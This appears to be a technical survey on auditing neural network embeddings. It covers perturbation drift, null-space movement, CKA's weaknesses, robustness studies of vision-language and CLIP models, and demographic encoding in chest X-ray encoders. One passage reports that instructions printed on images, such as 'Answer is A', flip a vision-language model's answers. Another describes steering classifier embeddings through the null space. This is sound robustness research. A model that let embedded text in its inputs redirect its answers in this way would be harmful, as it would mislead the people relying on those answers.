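A trajectory over perturbation severities compares versions of an input at one layer. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for example, plots of the last hidden layer show clusters of perturbed digits moving further from the clean ones as the perturbation grows.

Researchers also use "trajectory" for the path of one unchanged input through the layers. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) average the token vectors of a prompt at every layer of a language model. The path length is the sum of the distances between the averages at consecutive layers. They also measure how sharply the path turns, using the angle between consecutive steps v and v′, which is arccos(v·v′ / (‖v‖ ‖v′‖)).

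In three small models, the average turning angle was 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning and analogy prompts and 15 to 18 degrees for prompts that varied only in wording. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the angle reflects the complexity of the computation. The difference disappeared in untrained models, which is good evidence that it comes from training. However, the groups of prompts also differed in content and form, which could also explain the difference.

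Distances between embeddings from different layers are meaningful only if the layers share a coordinate system. Transformer layers roughly do, because each block adds its result to a running vector, but the stages of a ResNet do not, because they produce vectors of different sizes.

An auditor can avoid this problem by measuring drift at each layer. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) does so after each of a ResNet's four stages. The scale of the embeddings differs between layers, so the auditor should divide each drift by the control drift at the same layer. A sharp rise in this ratio suggests where the network starts to amplify the perturbation. The paper also measures how much of a linear probe's accuracy survives noise at each layer, which is more direct evidence of whether the class information is still there.

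### A large drift without a flip

A small example shows why drift alone isn't enough to rank inputs by risk. Two classes have centroids at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the decision boundary is the line x = 5. The same perturbation moves the embeddings of two images, both originally in class one.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Perturbed embedding | (1, 9) | (5.2, 0) |
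| Drift | 9 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the boundary before | 4 | 1 |
| Movement towards the boundary | 0 | 1.2 |
| Prediction flips | No | Yes |

Image 1 drifts 7.5 times as far as image 2, but only image 2 changes class. Dividing by control drift doesn't help, because it is the same for both images. A better measure of risk is the movement towards the boundary divided by the original distance to it. This is 0 for image 1 and 1.2 for image 2, and a value above 1 means the class has changed.

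An auditor who tests only the strongest perturbation can miss errors at lower severities. Suppose image 1 reaches (1, 9) by way of (5.5, 4). Its net displacement is still 9, but its path length is 12.7, and its prediction flips at the intermediate severity before flipping back.

Changes in distance to the centroids can also mislead. At first, image 1 is 1 unit from centroid one and 9 units from centroid two, a difference of 8. After the perturbation, the distances are 9.06 and 12.73. The image is exactly as far from the boundary as before, but the difference has shrunk to 3.67, which makes the image look more ambiguous. Comparing squared distances avoids this problem, because their difference is 80 both before the perturbation (81 − 1) and after it (162 − 82).

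### Movement that cannot change the prediction

If an embedding moves by v, the gap between a linear readout's scores for classes a and b changes by (w_a − w_b)·v, where w_a and w_b are the weights for the two classes. Only movement that changes these gaps can change the prediction. In the example, the score of class two minus the score of class one could be x − 5. Image 1 moves by (0, 9), which leaves the gap at −4. Image 2 moves by (1.2, 0), which takes the gap from −1 to +0.2, so class two now scores higher.

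Let W be the matrix with one class's weights in each row. The readout's null space is the set of movements v for which Wv = 0, so they leave every class score unchanged. In the earlier example with ten classes and 1,000 coordinates, the null space contains at least 990 of the 991 directions that can't change a prediction. The remaining direction may raise all ten scores equally.

Most of a random movement therefore has no effect on score gaps. On average, at most 0.009 of its squared length lies in directions that change them. For a drift of 10, the relevant movement is at most about 10 × √0.009 = 0.95. Perturbations of real inputs don't produce random movements, so an auditor has to measure the part that changes score gaps and the part that doesn't. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, gives the projection onto the null space.

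An auditor who has the scores and knows W can therefore already work out all the movement that affects the prediction, so measuring the embedding's drift at the readout's input adds only movement that doesn't affect the scores. That movement can still matter if somebody reuses the encoder for image search or trains a new readout on it, because the new use may depend on directions that the old readout ignores.

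A large null-space component can also accompany a real failure. *Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Idnani and colleagues that links errors on unfamiliar data to embeddings drifting into the null space. Moving an embedding within the null space can't cause an error by itself. But if a perturbation replaces the part of the embedding that the readout uses with a part it doesn't use, the gaps between scores shrink.

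### Class information in the null space

Yadid and colleagues looked for recognisable content in the null space of five ImageNet classifiers. They removed the null-space part from 10,000 embeddings per model, which left the class scores the same. They then used a linear map to translate the original and changed embeddings into CLIP's space, where they could compare them with text.

The researchers measured how much the removal changed the image's angle to the phrase "an image of a" followed by its class name. They also measured the angle between the whole translated embeddings before and after the removal. They wanted the first to be small relative to the second, because the null space would then mostly contain details such as background or colour.

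DinoViT, a vision transformer first trained without labels, did best in this comparison, and ResNext101 did worst. DinoViT's angle to the class name typically changed by less than one degree. The changes were larger in ResNet50 and varied between classes, with porcupines and sports cars among the most affected. So ResNet50's embeddings contained information about the class that its readout didn't use.

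In another test, the researchers moved sports-car embeddings towards the phrase "an image of a jellyfish", using only null-space directions. They chose the step so that the translated embedding turned by 40 degrees in every model. The angle to the jellyfish phrase changed by 12.0 degrees in ResNet50 and 5.0 degrees in DinoViT, while the class scores stayed the same. As a check, the supplement to *Make it SING* shows that null-space movements hardly changed the scores, while random movements of the same length changed them noticeably.

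The comparison between models is less convincing than the demonstration that the null space contains class information. DinoViT's embeddings have 1,024 coordinates and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so its null space may have as few as 24 dimensions. ResNet50's embeddings have 2,048 coordinates, so its null space has at least 1,048. DinoViT's null space may contain less class information simply because it is smaller, and this could also make the model harder to steer towards jellyfish.

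The results also depend on the translation into CLIP's space, although the order of the models stayed the same when the researchers replaced CLIP with another encoder. Yadid and colleagues describe the steering as a security risk, but they edited the embeddings directly. An attacker would need to find an image that produces such an embedding.

### Centred kernel alignment

Drift is measured for one input at a time, while centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of embeddings of the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced CKA for comparing the layers of neural networks. In a perturbation audit, the two sets are the embeddings of the original inputs and those of their perturbed versions.

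Let X and Y be the two sets, with one row per input, after subtracting each column's mean. The usual linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high if inputs that were close together in the first set are also close together in the second.

CKA can be close to 1 when a model has failed and low when nothing important has changed. The table shows this with two earlier toy examples. One is model B, whose classes sit at +0.2 and −0.2. The other is the embedding with a brightness coordinate of variance 100 and a class coordinate of variance 1.09, where the readout uses only the class coordinate.

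| Change | CKA | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Every point in model B moves by 0.5 | 1 | Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% |
| The class coordinate becomes 0 for every input | 0.9999 | Accuracy falls to chance |
| One class moves 20 units along the brightness coordinate | 0.50 | None |

The first error happens because subtracting the column means removes any movement that all the points share, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes. CKA also ignores rotations, reflections and changes in overall scale. If a perturbation reversed the sign of model B's coordinate, every prediction would be wrong and CKA would still be 1. Ignoring these changes is useful when comparing separately trained networks, whose coordinates need not match. In a perturbation audit, both sets of embeddings come from the same encoder, so ignoring these changes only discards information.

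The second error arises because CKA gives little weight to directions with low variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that CKA's response to a change in one principal component depends on the square of that component's variance. The class coordinate has about 1/92 of the variance of the brightness coordinate, so CKA gives it about 1/8,400 of the weight.

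The same problem occurs in real networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the CKA difference between two copies of BERT trained from different seeds. The change measured by CKA reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports that the corresponding figure for an image classifier is 99% of components.

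Ding and colleagues had better results with orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. It detected the change earlier than CKA did, but only after they had deleted about 85% of the components, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

The third row of the table illustrates the opposite error. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived a formula for how far CKA falls when some points move very far in one direction. In the brightness example, CKA falls to about 0.01. They also proved that CKA can fall this way while the same boundary separates the classes with the same margins. Moving a single outlier far enough can make CKA collapse.

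Small samples can also inflate standard CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the score approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when there are many more coordinates than inputs. With 50 inputs and 1,000 coordinates of pure noise, it is about 0.95. Lehmann and colleagues used a corrected version of CKA. They also recorded the average cosine similarity between each original and its perturbed version, and the participation ratio, which can reveal a loss of dimensions that CKA misses.

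A high CKA between two models on clean images doesn't mean they will respond alike to perturbations. Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differentiating image representations in terms of their local geometry* that models that arrange images similarly overall can differ strikingly in their sensitivity to small distortions. Their method searches for the two distortions that best separate a group of models by sensitivity. Across 26 layers of two image classifiers and their variants, these distortions distinguished ordinary networks from ones trained to resist adversarial attacks, regardless of architecture. An auditor could use such distortions to find differences between models, but would still need realistic perturbations to judge whether the differences matter in use.

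## What perturbation studies have found

Perturbation studies often find that a model's embeddings move while its answers stay the same. Researchers disagree about whether this movement predicts later errors. It is useful to an auditor only if it predicts errors that the model's answers, margins and confidence do not.

### Flips that nearly cancel

Wani and colleagues studied eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They describe one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, in most detail. They tested it on SEEDBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, and took the option with the highest probability as its answer, so chance variation in generated text couldn't change the answer. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 61.7%.

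The researchers made about 24 altered versions of each image. The answer changed for 7.9% of the versions, and 37.6% of the images had at least one version with a different answer. Sideways shifts changed the answer for 6.2% of the shifted versions, and did so at least once for 16.8% of the images.

Most of this instability did not show up in accuracy. Across 27,944 shifted versions, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct. Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.3 percentage points, although 4.7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. The remaining flips replaced one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect accuracy. When the researchers shrank the images, corrections outnumbered new errors by 106 to 95.

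Text printed on the image had the largest effect. An instruction such as "Answer is A" flipped 19.2% of answers, compared with 6.4% for random characters in the same box and 4.3% for an empty box, so the model was reacting mainly to the meaning of the text. Yet accuracy rose, because 881 answers changed from wrong to correct and 685 from correct to wrong.

This improvement comes from the design of the experiment. The overlays never named the option the model had already chosen, so they could name the correct option only if the model had been wrong. When it had been wrong, about one overlay in three named the correct option, and the model's answer became correct 22% of the time. If nearly all of these corrections came from overlays naming the correct option, the model followed about two-thirds of those overlays. When the model had been right, an overlay made it wrong only 10.7% of the time.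 This difference may arise because the model was less sure of its wrong answers, which an auditor could check by comparing margins on the unaltered images.

In two model families, the larger model was more accurate but flipped on more images. From Qwen3-VL-2B to the 4B version, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.4%, and the share of images with at least one flip rose from 37.6% to 47.6%. From Gemma-3-4B to Gemma-3-12B, accuracy rose from 47% to 53%, and the share with a flip rose from 47.1% to 67.1%. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B had the lowest share, at 19.9%, but its accuracy was only 33%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. A model whose answers hardly depend on the image will rarely flip when the image changes.

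All of these results come from the models' answers. An auditor could have obtained them without extracting a single embedding.

### How far the embeddings moved

Wani and colleagues also recorded embeddings in the language model's last layer at several points before and during the answer. At the last token before the answer to an open-ended question, the average cosine similarity between the original and altered versions was 0.989 for sideways shifts, 0.963 for rotation and 0.866 for text overlays. When the prompt listed the answer options, the similarity for text overlays was higher, at 0.918.

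When embeddings were averaged over the words of a freely worded answer, text overlays moved the embedding by 78% of the control drift, the typical distance between unrelated images. The researchers conclude that an overlay can move an image into a region normally occupied by other images, even if the answer stays the same.

That conclusion is stronger than the figure supports. The researchers acknowledge that an embedding averaged over generated words changes whenever the wording changes, and they prefer to base their conclusions about drift on other points. The figure also averages together images whose answers flipped and images whose answers stayed the same. The standard deviation was 89 percentage points, so some embeddings probably hardly moved while others moved further than the distance between unrelated images.

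The result also differs greatly between models. The table compares Qwen3-VL-2B with Gemma-3-4B. It uses embeddings from the same point in both models and shows drift as a percentage of each model's own control drift.

| Change to the image | Qwen: answers flipped | Qwen: drift | Gemma: answers flipped | Gemma: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 6.2% | 4% | 9.7% | 10% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 5% | 10.2% | 11% |
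| Shrinking | 7.9% | 5% | 7.1% | 8% |
| Shrinking and padding | 8.0% | 6% | 11.4% | 13% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 9% | 17.3% | 20% |
| Text overlay | 19.2% | 78% | 20.3% | 18% |

Within each model, the changes that moved embeddings further generally flipped more answers. The only exception was in Gemma, where rotation moved embeddings slightly further than text overlays did but flipped fewer answers. Ranking the types of change by embedding drift therefore gives almost the same order as ranking them by flip rate, but flip rate measures the effect on answers directly.

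Drift is much less useful for comparing the two models. Text overlays flipped about a fifth of answers in both, and they flipped at least one answer for more images in Gemma (32.7%) than in Qwen (23.9%). Relative drift, however, was more than four times as large in Qwen, so an auditor who compared only drift would wrongly conclude that Qwen was far more vulnerable to printed text.

Another measurement comes closer to linking embeddings with individual failures. Wani and colleagues summed the squared distances between the embeddings of neighbouring image patches, before and after altering each image. On average, this sum changed more when the model's answer flipped than when it didn't. But they measured the sum and the flip on the same altered image, so an auditor who has the measurement can already see whether the answer flipped.

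Movement can also reduce some errors. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, the same changes made the model more likely to answer "no", which was also its answer to nearly every question about a blank image. It reported fewer objects that weren't there but missed more that were. The size of the drift does not indicate which effect matters more.

### Large drift with little effect on the score

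The link between drift and decisions is easier to study in CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of text descriptions. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, used CLIP to sort road scenes into hazardous and safe. The hazard score is the image's highest similarity to any of six hazard phrases, such as "a cyclist in the lane", minus its highest similarity to any of five safe phrases, such as "a clear lane ahead", and a scene with a positive score is classed as hazardous.

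Richards's test set contained 2,000 road images, each with seven types of corruption at five severities. The table gives the rank correlation between drift and the change in the hazard score, and the share of verdicts that flipped in each direction.

| Corruption | Correlation | All flips | Hazard to safe | Safe to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Lower resolution | 0.62 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
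| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Covering part of the image | 0.27 | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |

Embedding drift predicted changes in the score fairly well for JPEG compression but poorly when part of the image was covered. Motion blur flipped the most verdicts, though it didn't move embeddings the most. Richards found that motion blur and covering both changed the score a lot relative to the drift, while JPEG compression moved embeddings substantially but affected the verdict less.

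The direction of the flips also matters for safety. Motion blur mostly made CLIP miss hazards, while covering part of the image mostly caused false alarms. Drift is a length, so it can't distinguish these two failures, but the sign of the score can. Richards counted flips against CLIP's own classification of the clean image rather than correct labels, so some flips may have corrected a mistake.

As with a linear readout, the effect of a movement on the score depends on its direction. Suppose the same hazard phrase and the same safe phrase remain the best matches after the corruption, and let g be the difference between their text embeddings. If the image embedding moves by v, the score changes by

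g·v = ‖g‖ · ‖v‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between g and v. The change therefore can't exceed ‖g‖ times the drift. Richards estimated ‖g‖ at between 0.70 and 1.10, depending on the phrases.

The best-matching phrases often changed, especially under motion blur, but a looser limit on the hazard score still holds. All the text embeddings have length 1, so the similarity to any one phrase can't change by more than the drift. The hazard score is the difference between two such similarities, so it can't change by more than twice the drift. A small enough drift therefore can't change the verdict.

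Richards estimated by eye from a plot that the largest changes in the score were only about 0.05 to 0.07 times the drift. Dividing by ‖g‖ gives a cosine of about 0.05 to 0.10, so even these movements were at 84 to 87 degrees to the direction that matters for the decision. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space, the size of the smallest released CLIP embeddings, typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The corruptions therefore changed the score little more than random movements of the same length might have.

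Such small changes can still flip a verdict if the clean image's score is close to zero. Richards compares drift with the change in the score, but doesn't test whether drift predicts flips better than the clean image's score does.

### Drift and error across types of corruption

Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, followed images through every layer of a vision transformer. At each layer they averaged the patch vectors and compared the clean image's average with that of its corrupted version. They used CIFAR-100-C, which contains small photographs with 15 types of corruption at five severities, giving 75 conditions with 10,000 images each.

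Across these conditions, relative drift and error rate had a correlation of 0.73 (0.78 when calculated from ranks), so drift accounts for about 53% of the variation in error rates. However, stronger corruption generally increases both drift and error, which can produce a high correlation even if drift adds no information once the severity is known. Comparing conditions at the same severity avoids this problem, and their error rates can still differ widely. At the highest severity, the model was right on 86.0% of images with altered brightness but only 42.0% of those with Gaussian noise.

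Even a perfect correlation between average drift and error rate across conditions wouldn't identify the images that will fail. Suppose one corruption produces an average drift of 2 and an error rate of 10%, and another produces an average drift of 6 and an error rate of 50%. Average drift predicts the error rate perfectly, but within each condition the misclassified images may have moved exactly as far as the correctly classified ones.

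When the corrupted images are unlabelled, drift could be a valuable way to predict the error rate of a whole condition, but only if it does so better than the flip rate. The flip rate needs no labels either, and an auditor who can measure drift already has the pairs of clean and corrupted images needed to count flips.

Sabour and colleagues also tried to reduce the drift, which could provide stronger evidence than a correlation. They added small components to the frozen model and trained them to bring the embeddings of corrupted images closer to those of clean ones. They tested on each type of corruption after training on the other 14. At the highest severity, average accuracy on CIFAR-100-C rose from 61.6% to 78.2%, compared with 75.7% for the best rival method.

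The training also pushed the class scores for corrupted images towards those for clean images. The version that reached 78.2% then adjusted the strength of its corrections to make its predictions on new images more confident. Either step could account for part of the improvement, so the result doesn't show that smaller drift alone made the model more accurate. Training the same components to match only the class scores would be a useful comparison. On ImageNet-C, a version without the final adjustment raised accuracy from 55.5% to 60.7%, but four of the rival methods did better.

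### Whether a class stays in one piece

Average drift doesn't show whether the members of a class move together or apart. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) studies this with persistent homology, a method for describing the shape of a set of points at many scales. It links any two embeddings closer than a chosen distance to see which groups form. At a distance of zero, each point is its own group, and as the distance grows, the groups merge until only one remains.

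Athreya and Rosen find groups in the embeddings at several layers and check whether each group contains a single class. They apply the method to noisy inputs and compressed models as well as to ordinary ones. Unlike a t-SNE or UMAP plot, the method doesn't reduce the embeddings to two dimensions before finding the groups.

A perturbation can split a class into separate groups with or without causing errors. Suppose class one has members at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, class two has members at 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the decision boundary is at 6.5. Linking points up to 1 unit apart gives two groups. If a perturbation moves the members at 2 and 3 to 5 and 6, class one splits into two groups, but every group still contains only one class and every prediction is correct. If it moves them to 7 and 8 instead, every group still contains only one class, but the model gets both inputs wrong.

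A perturbation can split a class's embeddings into pure groups, each containing only members of that class, with or without a loss of accuracy. Pure groups indicate that the embeddings still distinguish the classes, perhaps well enough for a new readout to separate them, but the current readout may misclassify some members. The split is useful to an auditor because the members that moved may share a feature that makes them sensitive to the perturbation.

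### Embeddings that move too little

Embeddings that move less under perturbation aren't always better. Lehmann and colleagues compared 16 frozen image encoders on satellite and aerial images. Eight were trained on such images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a random baseline. The researchers trained a linear probe on each encoder's embeddings of clean images and tested it on images with artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur. The first two groups had almost the same average accuracy on clean images, 84.7% and 83.9%.

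Under medium cloud, average accuracy across all the encoders fell from 84% to 34%, and under the heaviest cloud it fell to 15%. Confidence fell much less. On average, 9.9% of the corrupted test images had embedding drift above the median and a wrong prediction made with more than 90% confidence.

That is a worrying number of confident errors, but it doesn't show that drift helps to find them. Half of the images have above-median drift by definition, so if 19.8% of all predictions were confident errors unrelated to drift, half of those errors would still fall in the high-drift group, giving the same 9.9%. To judge whether drift is informative, an auditor also needs the share of confident errors among images with below-median drift.

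Encoders trained on satellite or aerial images had an average CKA of 0.82 between their clean and corrupted embeddings, compared with 0.61 for encoders trained on ordinary photographs. Although the arrangement of their embeddings changed less, the satellite and aerial encoders unexpectedly made more than twice as many confident errors with above-median drift (14% of images against 6%). In all 15 combinations of three corruption types and five severities, encoders with higher CKA tended to show a larger increase in calibration error, but the link was statistically significant in only six.

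Lehmann and colleagues suggest that if an embedding stays almost the same when clouds hide the scene, the probe has no signal that would lower its confidence. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it. One encoder, Panopticon, had the fewest confident errors despite a high CKA of 0.79. The two groups of encoders differ in architecture and size as well as training images. Because CKA ignores movement that all inputs share, a high value doesn't prove that individual embeddings stayed in place.

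These experiments reveal a weakness of checks based only on outputs. The researchers tried rejecting the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence, a common way to avoid errors. This helped less as the corruption grew stronger, and eventually hardly at all, because the model made many of its errors with high confidence. Distance from the training data in embedding space might identify inputs that a confidence check misses, but the researchers leave this to future work. An auditor could also discover the overall failure more easily by testing the model on a few dozen labelled images with medium cloud, where its accuracy was 34%.

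### Does hidden drift signal fragility?

Wani and colleagues distinguish between a model that keeps its answer because its internal state is stable and one that keeps it only by luck after its embedding has moved. In the second case, they suspect that another small change could flip the answer. A different task that uses the same embedding might also fail.

A counterargument is that much of this movement is harmless and expected. Movement in the readout's null space can't change any class score, and Richards found that corruptions moved CLIP's embeddings almost entirely in directions with little effect on the classification. Some movement is even desirable. If somebody prints "Answer is A" on a photograph, a model that can describe photographs should represent the new text so that it can answer questions about what the text says. Giving the original and altered photographs the same embedding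 would make an encoder less useful rather than more robust.

Large drift behind unchanged answers is consistent with both arguments, so more examples of it won't settle the dispute, but changing the same inputs further could. If drift signals fragility, inputs that have already moved far should then fail more often than inputs that have moved little. If drift is harmless, the two groups should fail equally often once the auditor accounts for how close each input was to the boundary at the start.

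The starting margin matters because it is a simpler explanation for later failures. In a separate experiment, Wani and colleagues removed more and more detail from images and found that margins shrank gradually. A shrinking margin can therefore give warning before an answer flips, and measuring it requires only the model's scores. For an image classifier under corruption, Chou and colleagues even found that ordinary accuracy was a better guide than embedding geometry.

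### A test that would decide it

To test whether drift adds information, an auditor could apply a mild change to many inputs and keep those whose answers stay the same. For each one, the auditor would record the drift, along with the confidence and margin before and after the change. The auditor would then apply a different change, or photograph the same scenes again under other conditions, and see which answers become wrong. Drift is informative if adding it to confidence and margin improves predictions of these failures.

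Suppose 1,000 inputs keep their answers at first, and 100 of them fail later. Half of the 1,000 have high drift. The table shows how many fail in each half.

| | High drift | Low drift |
|---|---|---|
| Small margin | 64 of 320 fail (20%) | 16 of 80 fail (20%) |
| Large margin | 6 of 180 fail (3.3%) | 14 of 420 fail (3.3%) |
| All inputs | 70 of 500 fail (14%) | 30 of 500 fail (6%) |

Inputs with high drift fail more than twice as often as those with low drift, but only because they more often have small margins. Among inputs with similar margins, the failure rate doesn't vary with drift. Drift therefore reveals no fragility that the margins miss, and the margins were available without extracting embeddings.

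The auditor should set any drift threshold on some images and test it on others. The test should also use a different kind of perturbation, because a large drift under light blur may predict failure under heavy blur without revealing any wider weakness. Measuring the accuracy of a linear probe on the moved embeddings, as *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* does, would also help.

None of these studies appears to have run this test. Wani and colleagues come close by comparing neighbouring patches, but they relate that comparison to flips on the same altered images. Sabour and colleagues compare average drift and error across conditions, and Lehmann and colleagues relate each image's drift to the model's confidence and correctness under the same corruption.

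Running it would not require new experiments, though. Wani and colleagues have margins and embeddings for about 24 versions of each image, so they could test whether drift under a sideways shift predicts a flip under rotation. Richards has five severities per corruption and could check whether drift at the mildest level predicts which verdicts flip at the strongest, beyond what the clean image's hazard score predicts. Testing whether such flips occur with real cameras on real roads would require repeated photographs of the same scenes, which neither dataset has.

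## Testing whether an encoded attribute affects predictions

An embedding can contain information that the readout never uses, as the null-space experiments on ImageNet classifiers showed. In medical audits, that information may be a patient's sex, age or race. Researchers have decoded all three from the embeddings of chest X-rays, which raises the concern that disease predictions depend on them. Decoding an attribute doesn't settle that question, so an auditor needs to measure three quantities separately:

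- Encoding is how well a classifier can decode the attribute from the embedding.
- Dependence is how much predictive performance falls when the attribute's signal is removed.
- The subgroup gap is the difference in performance between groups of patients.

### Group differences in the leading components

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared two encoders on X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. One was a foundation model, a general-purpose encoder that others can build on. Its developers had trained it on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The other was a baseline network trained on CheXpert to detect diseases.

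The researchers first resampled the test images so that differences in age, disease rates and the number of patients in each racial group wouldn't affect the comparison. They then drew 1,000 patients each from the Asian, Black and White groups and projected their embeddings onto the leading principal components. They compared each pair of groups on each component with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test computes the share of each group that lies below every possible cut-off value and uses the largest difference between the two shares.

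In both encoders, the first three components mainly separated diseased from healthy patients. Each component had one test comparing the sexes and three comparing pairs of racial groups, for 12 tests per encoder. After correction for multiple testing, 10 of the 12 were significant in the foundation model and 4 in the baseline. Men and women differed significantly on all three components in the foundation model and on none in the baseline.

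A small difference between the groups can produce a significant result. With 1,000 patients in each of two groups, the largest difference in shares exceeds about 0.06 by chance only 5% of the time. If one group's values are just 0.2 standard deviations higher, the expected difference is about 0.08, so a single test will usually detect it. But a classifier that used this component to tell the groups apart would have an AUROC of only 0.56. The tests also don't show whether a readout uses the difference.

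Glocker and colleagues therefore trained three classifiers on the foundation model's embeddings, one linear and two with several layers. They measured performance with Youden's J, the share of ill patients a model detects minus the share of healthy patients it flags. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged 20% of healthy patients overall. For the label "no finding", J was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the model's average across groups. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), J was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These differences are relative, so a model with an average J of 0.50 for pleural effusion would have a J of about 0.44 for Black patients.

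The outputs alone would have revealed a problem. All three classifiers performed worse overall than the baseline and were much worse at detecting enlarged hearts in every group. Comparing performance across subgroups showed the disparities directly. The embedding analysis suggested an explanation for them, but evidence from two models isn't enough to establish it.

The two encoders also differed in their training. The baseline's encoder had learned from CheXpert images, while the foundation model's developers let users obtain embeddings but not adjust the encoder. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may partly explain the disparities. They also note that most of the foundation model's training X-rays came from India, but they couldn't test whether this mattered.

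### Encoding and fairness gaps across many models

Comparing many models gives better evidence of a general relationship. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They varied the disease label, the demographic attribute, the training method, its settings and the random seed. To measure encoding, they froze each encoder and trained a new readout to predict the attribute.

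They measured fairness by the errors most likely to delay treatment. For a disease, this was the difference between groups in the share of ill patients the model missed. For "no finding", it was the difference in the share of ill patients the model called healthy. The largest gaps, between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, reached 30 percentage points.

Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models use demographic shortcuts, although they note that a model may encode an attribute without using it. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether the models use the attribute, because some training settings might strengthen the encoding and widen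 the gap for separate reasons.

Their experiments with training methods are closer to a direct test. DANN trains the encoder so that a second network can't tell the groups apart, while GroupDRO gives more weight to the group on which the model does worst. With standard training, the rate at which models missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Both methods could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. DANN's success supports the idea that demographic information contributed to the gap, but the method retrains the whole encoder and may change other features too. GroupDRO can reduce the gap without specifically targeting the encoding.

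### Race information without a racial gap

Mammography provides a contrasting case. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) trained models to sort mammograms into four categories of breast density. They used data from 23,057 women and trained one model on data from Black women, one on data from White women and one on data from both groups.

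They then froze the encoders and trained new readouts to distinguish Black from White women. The AUROC was 0.81 for the encoder trained only on Black women, 0.83 for the one trained only on White women and 0.79 for the one trained on both. The first two encoders could not have learned a shortcut from racial differences in density, because each was trained on only one group. Their embeddings still contained enough information to decode race, probably because features useful for judging density also differ between the groups.

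Density predictions were 80% to 83% accurate for every combination of model and racial group. This range held even for Asian women, who were not in any model's training data and had much denser breasts on average. Strong encoding of an attribute therefore doesn't necessarily lead to an accuracy gap between subgroups.

Training on a single group is a useful control for an auditor who can train models. Khara and colleagues found that training on both groups did not make race easier to decode. If it had, that could have been a sign that the model had learned to use race. They also found no racial grouping in t-SNE plots of the density models, so the plots alone would have made it seem that the embeddings held little information about race.

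### Removing an attribute from the embedding

Residualisation is a way to test dependence without retraining the encoder. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, applied it to 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images from 60,518 patients. They tested 24 attributes: age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnoses from hospital records. For each attribute, they measured the effect on ten X-ray findings with six frozen encoders, which makes 1,440 combinations. The procedure has four steps:

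1. Regress the embedding on the attribute. This fits a linear model that predicts each coordinate of the embedding from the attribute. For an attribute with two values, the fit is essentially the average of each group.
2. Subtract the fitted values from every patient's embedding.
3. Retrain the classifier for the finding on the adjusted embeddings, with the same settings as before.
4. Compare the AUROC of the two classifiers on held-out patients. The drop is the dependence.

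If h is a patient's embedding, a the attribute and ĥ(a) the fitted value, then

dependence = AUROC(h) − AUROC(h − ĥ(a))

Suppose one coordinate averages 0.6 for men and 0.2 for women. Subtracting the average for each patient's sex gives 0.3 for both a man with a value of 0.9 and a woman with a value of 0.5. This removes the difference between the group averages but keeps the differences between patients of the same sex.

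The table shows results for seven of the attributes. Encoding is the AUROC of a linear probe, except for age, where it is the share of variance that a linear model explains. The last column shows how strongly each attribute is associated with the ten findings in the hospital's data. It gives the average absolute value of the log odds ratio, where the odds ratio is the odds of a finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among those without it. A value of 0 means no association.

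| Attribute | Encoding | Dependence | Rank among 24 | Association with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
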